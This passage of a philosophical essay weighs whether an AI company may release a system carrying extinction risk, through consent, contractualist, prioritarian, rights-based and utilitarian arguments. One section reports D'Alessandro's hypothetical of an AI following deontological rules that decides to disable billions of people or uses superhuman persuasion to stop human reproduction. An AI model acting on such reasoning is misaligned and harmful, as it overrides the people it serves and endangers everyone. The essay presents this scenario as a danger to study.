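The young, however, need to gain much more than the old. The table also compares releasing the system now only with never releasing it, but a company can wait. Suppose the risk is 10% now but would fall to 2% after ten years of safety research, and a successful release would cure everyone still alive. Suppose also that, without the cure, a 20-year-old has a 1% chance of dying in those ten years and an 80-year-old has a 60% chance. Releasing now gives both a 90% chance of being alive to benefit. Waiting gives the 20-year-old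 a 97% chance but the 80-year-old only 39%.

The interests of the old and the young therefore conflict, and a company that releases now favours the old. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would probably favour waiting, because the young are more numerous and have more years to lose, but the 80-year-old would then have a complaint. The gains could also be unequal for other reasons. For example, a cure that only rich countries can afford does nothing for a healthy person in a poor country who bears the same risk of extinction.

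Some people would refuse the gamble even if it improved their life expectancy. A Stockholm University research project proposes that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her attitude to risk. On that view, a cautious person has a stronger complaint against Launch than an adventurous one facing the same odds. Refusal also matters in itself, since a surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation succeeds.

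A company can't get consent the way a surgeon does, though. Häggström points out, following Hansson, that if everyone had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and anything less than a veto leaves people unable to opt out. A ban also affects people without their consent, such as patients who would gladly take the risk for a cure. Häggström concludes that informed consent is the wrong model, but that companies still need collective consent from the public. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. Voters in one country still could not consent on behalf of the people elsewhere whom the release endangers.

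### Contractualism

A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits Launch. If the release improves everyone's prospects, probably nobody can. Frick justifies mass vaccination this way. If most people gain nothing, each of them has a complaint of 0.00001 units against the safer release and 1 unit against the riskier one. On the scale used earlier, 1 unit is about three months' lost work.

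Comparing these complaints only by size has the disturbing result that the company's founder could impose a 1% chance of extinction to save her business. She might lose 24 units if she had to cancel the release, and 24 is more than 1. A contractualist can reply that what people can reasonably demand depends on more than how much they stand to lose, and that a person has little standing to insist on a principle that lets her risk other people's lives for her own profit. This reply is plausible, but it relies on the difference between endangering people and not helping them, which the size of a complaint doesn't measure.

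The contractualist can also answer by appealing to accumulated risk. She is supposed to test a general principle, and a principle that allowed this company to impose a 1% risk would allow others to do the same. After 69 such releases, the chance of extinction would be about one-half, and each person's complaint would be worth about 50 units, twice the founder's. This argument has little force against releases that each carry a one-in-ten-million risk, since about 100,000 of them would add up to only a 1% risk.

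Contractualists object to extinction for narrower reasons than most people do. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. She thinks a contractualist can count only the last two, because the others give no individual a complaint. Launching a dangerous AI system is therefore wrong because of what it may do to people who exist, and the loss of humanity's future does not add to the objection.

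She also finds no obvious objection to an extinction that everyone chose freely, for example by having no children. Some philosophers reply that nothing in contractualism prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. The objection to Launch doesn't depend on that dispute, since Launch could kill 8 billion people who haven't agreed to it.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians usually oppose Launch, but their reasons depend on who would gain. Suppose everyone's well-being is at 64, death counts as 0, and the release carries a 1% risk of death. A planner who maximises expected well-being would accept the risk if a successful release gave each person about 0.65 units. Under ex post priority, again using the square root of well-being, she would require 1.3 units, because each unit lost in a fall from 64 to 0 matters more than each unit gained above 64.

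The verdict can change if the release helps badly off people. For example, a successful release might raise 1 billion people from a well-being level of 25 to 49, while the other 7 billion stay at 64.

| Rule | Highest extinction risk it accepts |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 4.8% |
| Ex ante priority | 6.2% |
| Ex post priority | 3.2% |

All three rules permit the riskier Launch. Even ex post priority, the most cautious of them, would let the company accept a 3% chance of killing 8 billion people to help 1 billion, while the other 7 billion bore the risk without benefiting. Some of those 7 billion might accept the risk out of concern for the poor, but the company hasn't asked them. Prioritarianism is a view about how much each person's gains and losses count, and lack of consent is neither a gain nor a loss, so a prioritarian who thinks consent matters needs a separate principle.

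### Rights and the rival company

Lack of consent is central to the rights-based objection. If exposing people to a 1% risk of death without their consent violates a constraint, the company may not do it merely because the benefits are larger. Threshold deontology might permit violating the constraint when the stakes are high enough, but the company would have to show that the release prevented something comparably bad.

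Companies often claim that releasing a risky system reduces the overall risk of extinction, because a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system. Suppose the rival's version would carry a 2% risk, and a company can stop the rival by releasing a version with a 1% risk. In a population of 8 billion, the release would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so a planner who maximises expected value would approve. Someone who accepts a strict constraint against endangering people would object that the rival's wrongdoing doesn't permit the company to endanger them. This objection seems too strict, because people exposed to either danger would prefer the smaller one.

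D'Alessandro endorses a less rigid version, the philosopher Unruh's principle that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, other things being equal, if the act doesn't increase anyone's risk beforehand. If the safer system would replace the more dangerous one, nobody's risk goes up, and the company is much less to blame.

The excuse works only if the rival stops. If the rival releases its system anyway, the combined risk is about 3%, and the company has made everyone's position worse. A company that relied on this excuse would also have to support a ban on both systems if one were possible, since a ban would protect people better than either release.

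### Harm that nobody can repair

Companies usually justify dangerous but useful activities partly by promising to compensate the people they injure. Endörfer, writing on contractualist accounts of risk, thinks compensation is likely to be immensely important in making highly beneficial activities acceptable to the people they put at risk. Without it, those who happen to be injured would bear the harm of activities that benefit everyone else.

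Repair is impossible after an extinction, so corrective justice can't justify Launch. A release that could kill everyone can't be one of the acts that Gardner considers wrong only if the agent fails to repair the harm. The company could pay people in advance for the risk, but people who had no power to refuse would hardly be selling their safety.

Holm's second response to the paralysis problem has the same difficulty. If justified infringements create a duty to compensate, the company owes something to all 8 billion people it exposed to the risk. But if the release turns out to be safe, none of them has lost anything that is easy to measure, and if it causes extinction, no one is left to compensate. Corrective justice therefore gives a good reason to prevent such a release, but little guidance on how large a risk is too large.

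### When deontological principles favour extinction

D'Alessandro argues that several principles that seem cautious about harm can make extinction look acceptable, or even desirable. He is discussing what an AI system built to follow deontological rules might do, but his argument also bears on whether those rules condemn extinction. One version of the argument starts from moderate deontology, which weighs harms much more heavily than benefits.

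1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will experience both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a kind of harming, and causing pleasures is a kind of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

The philosopher David Benatar argues that it is wrong to have children, and humanity would die out if nobody had them. D'Alessandro notes that contractualists and rights theorists can also conclude that having children is wrong if they hold that nobody may impose serious harm on a person without her consent, since a child can't consent to being born.

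Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) extend this idea in *The paralysis argument*. Ordinary acts have enormous unforeseeable effects over the long run. D'Alessandro explains that a short car journey can change when couples conceive, so that different people come to exist, who will both suffer and cause harm. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to argue for a demanding duty to help people in the far future. Unruh's principle seems a better answer, because driving to the shops doesn't raise any particular person's risk of harm.

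The argument against having children is weak at its third premise. The separateness of persons supports that premise when one person suffers so that another may gain, but gives it little support when the pains and pleasures belong to one child, as they did to the dental patient. This reply is weaker for children whose lives will be mostly bad.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not excuse Launch. Killing people who already exist is a serious harm under all these principles, and a gradual end to births is different from a catastrophe that kills everyone. D'Alessandro worries that a powerful AI system might not respect the difference. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongs and expected humans to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, it might decide that disabling 10 billion people was better than helping to create 10²³. It might also use superhuman persuasion to get people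 to stop reproducing, and he would regard the resulting extinction as a tragedy even if it were voluntary in some sense.

He doesn't accuse people who hold these views of favouring extinction. Most would give up a principle if they learned that it led to extinction, whereas an AI system might act on it. One remedy he considers is to count harms only twice as much as similar benefits, which might make having children permissible. But he points out that the closer the weights are to equal, the more the theory resembles one that judges acts by their consequences.

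Taurek's view has a different problem, because if numbers don't count, exposing 8 billion people to a 1% risk of death is no worse than exposing one person to it. Taurek can still condemn Launch, since the company wrongs at least one person, but he can't explain why it would be worse than making one person play Russian roulette with a hundred chambers. D'Alessandro also considers a choice between extinction and the loss of half the population, in which a fair coin gives an even chance of extinction and a lottery weighted by numbers gives one chance in three. He notes that partial aggregators avoid Taurek's indifference to numbers because they add up deaths.

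### Utilitarian thinking inside AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the opposite charge, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. It is referring to total utilitarians, who give no special weight to human beings. As in Hong's example, they would approve of replacing humans with digital minds that get more well-being from the same resources.

The essay cites work in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives such minds 99.99% of resources and reserves 0.01% for humans. The essay argues that a utilitarian who couldn't secure both shares would choose the machines' share. It also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction if morally superior AI replaced us.

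The AI Frontiers article concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, and that there is no conclusive proof that any AI is sentient. Much of its evidence consists of career histories and personal ties between people at AI companies and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. This evidence shows that these people know utilitarian ideas well, but not that they would gamble with human survival. Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate.

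Utilitarians have good replies to the charge of haste. Extinction is irreversible, so someone unsure whether AI systems can be happy should wait until she knows more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, because the future is so long, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of millions of years in settling space in return for a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk. A utilitarian who followed that advice would be very reluctant to hurry a release. But someone who thought happy machines would be just as good as happy humans might still not count our replacement as a catastrophe, and this possibility is the essay's main concern.

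Utilitarianism also probably does not explain why companies take the risk. Häggström suggests other motives, including commercial pressure and the beliefs that someone else will build the technology anyway and that one's own company will handle it better. None of these depends on a theory about the total happiness of the universe. A utilitarian who cared only about people now alive would reject the riskier Launch unless its expected benefits outweighed 80 million deaths, which is a stricter test than many commercial products face.

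Eigenism, proposed as a replacement for utilitarianism, holds that we should care more about the well-being of people who are more closely connected to us. This avoids the conclusion that we should hand the world over to machines, and it fits the way parents feel about their children. But it is a poor guide for a company that could harm everyone on Earth. Nearly all the people Launch endangers are strangers to its developers, so a developer who followed Eigenism would care less about them and find the risk easier to accept.
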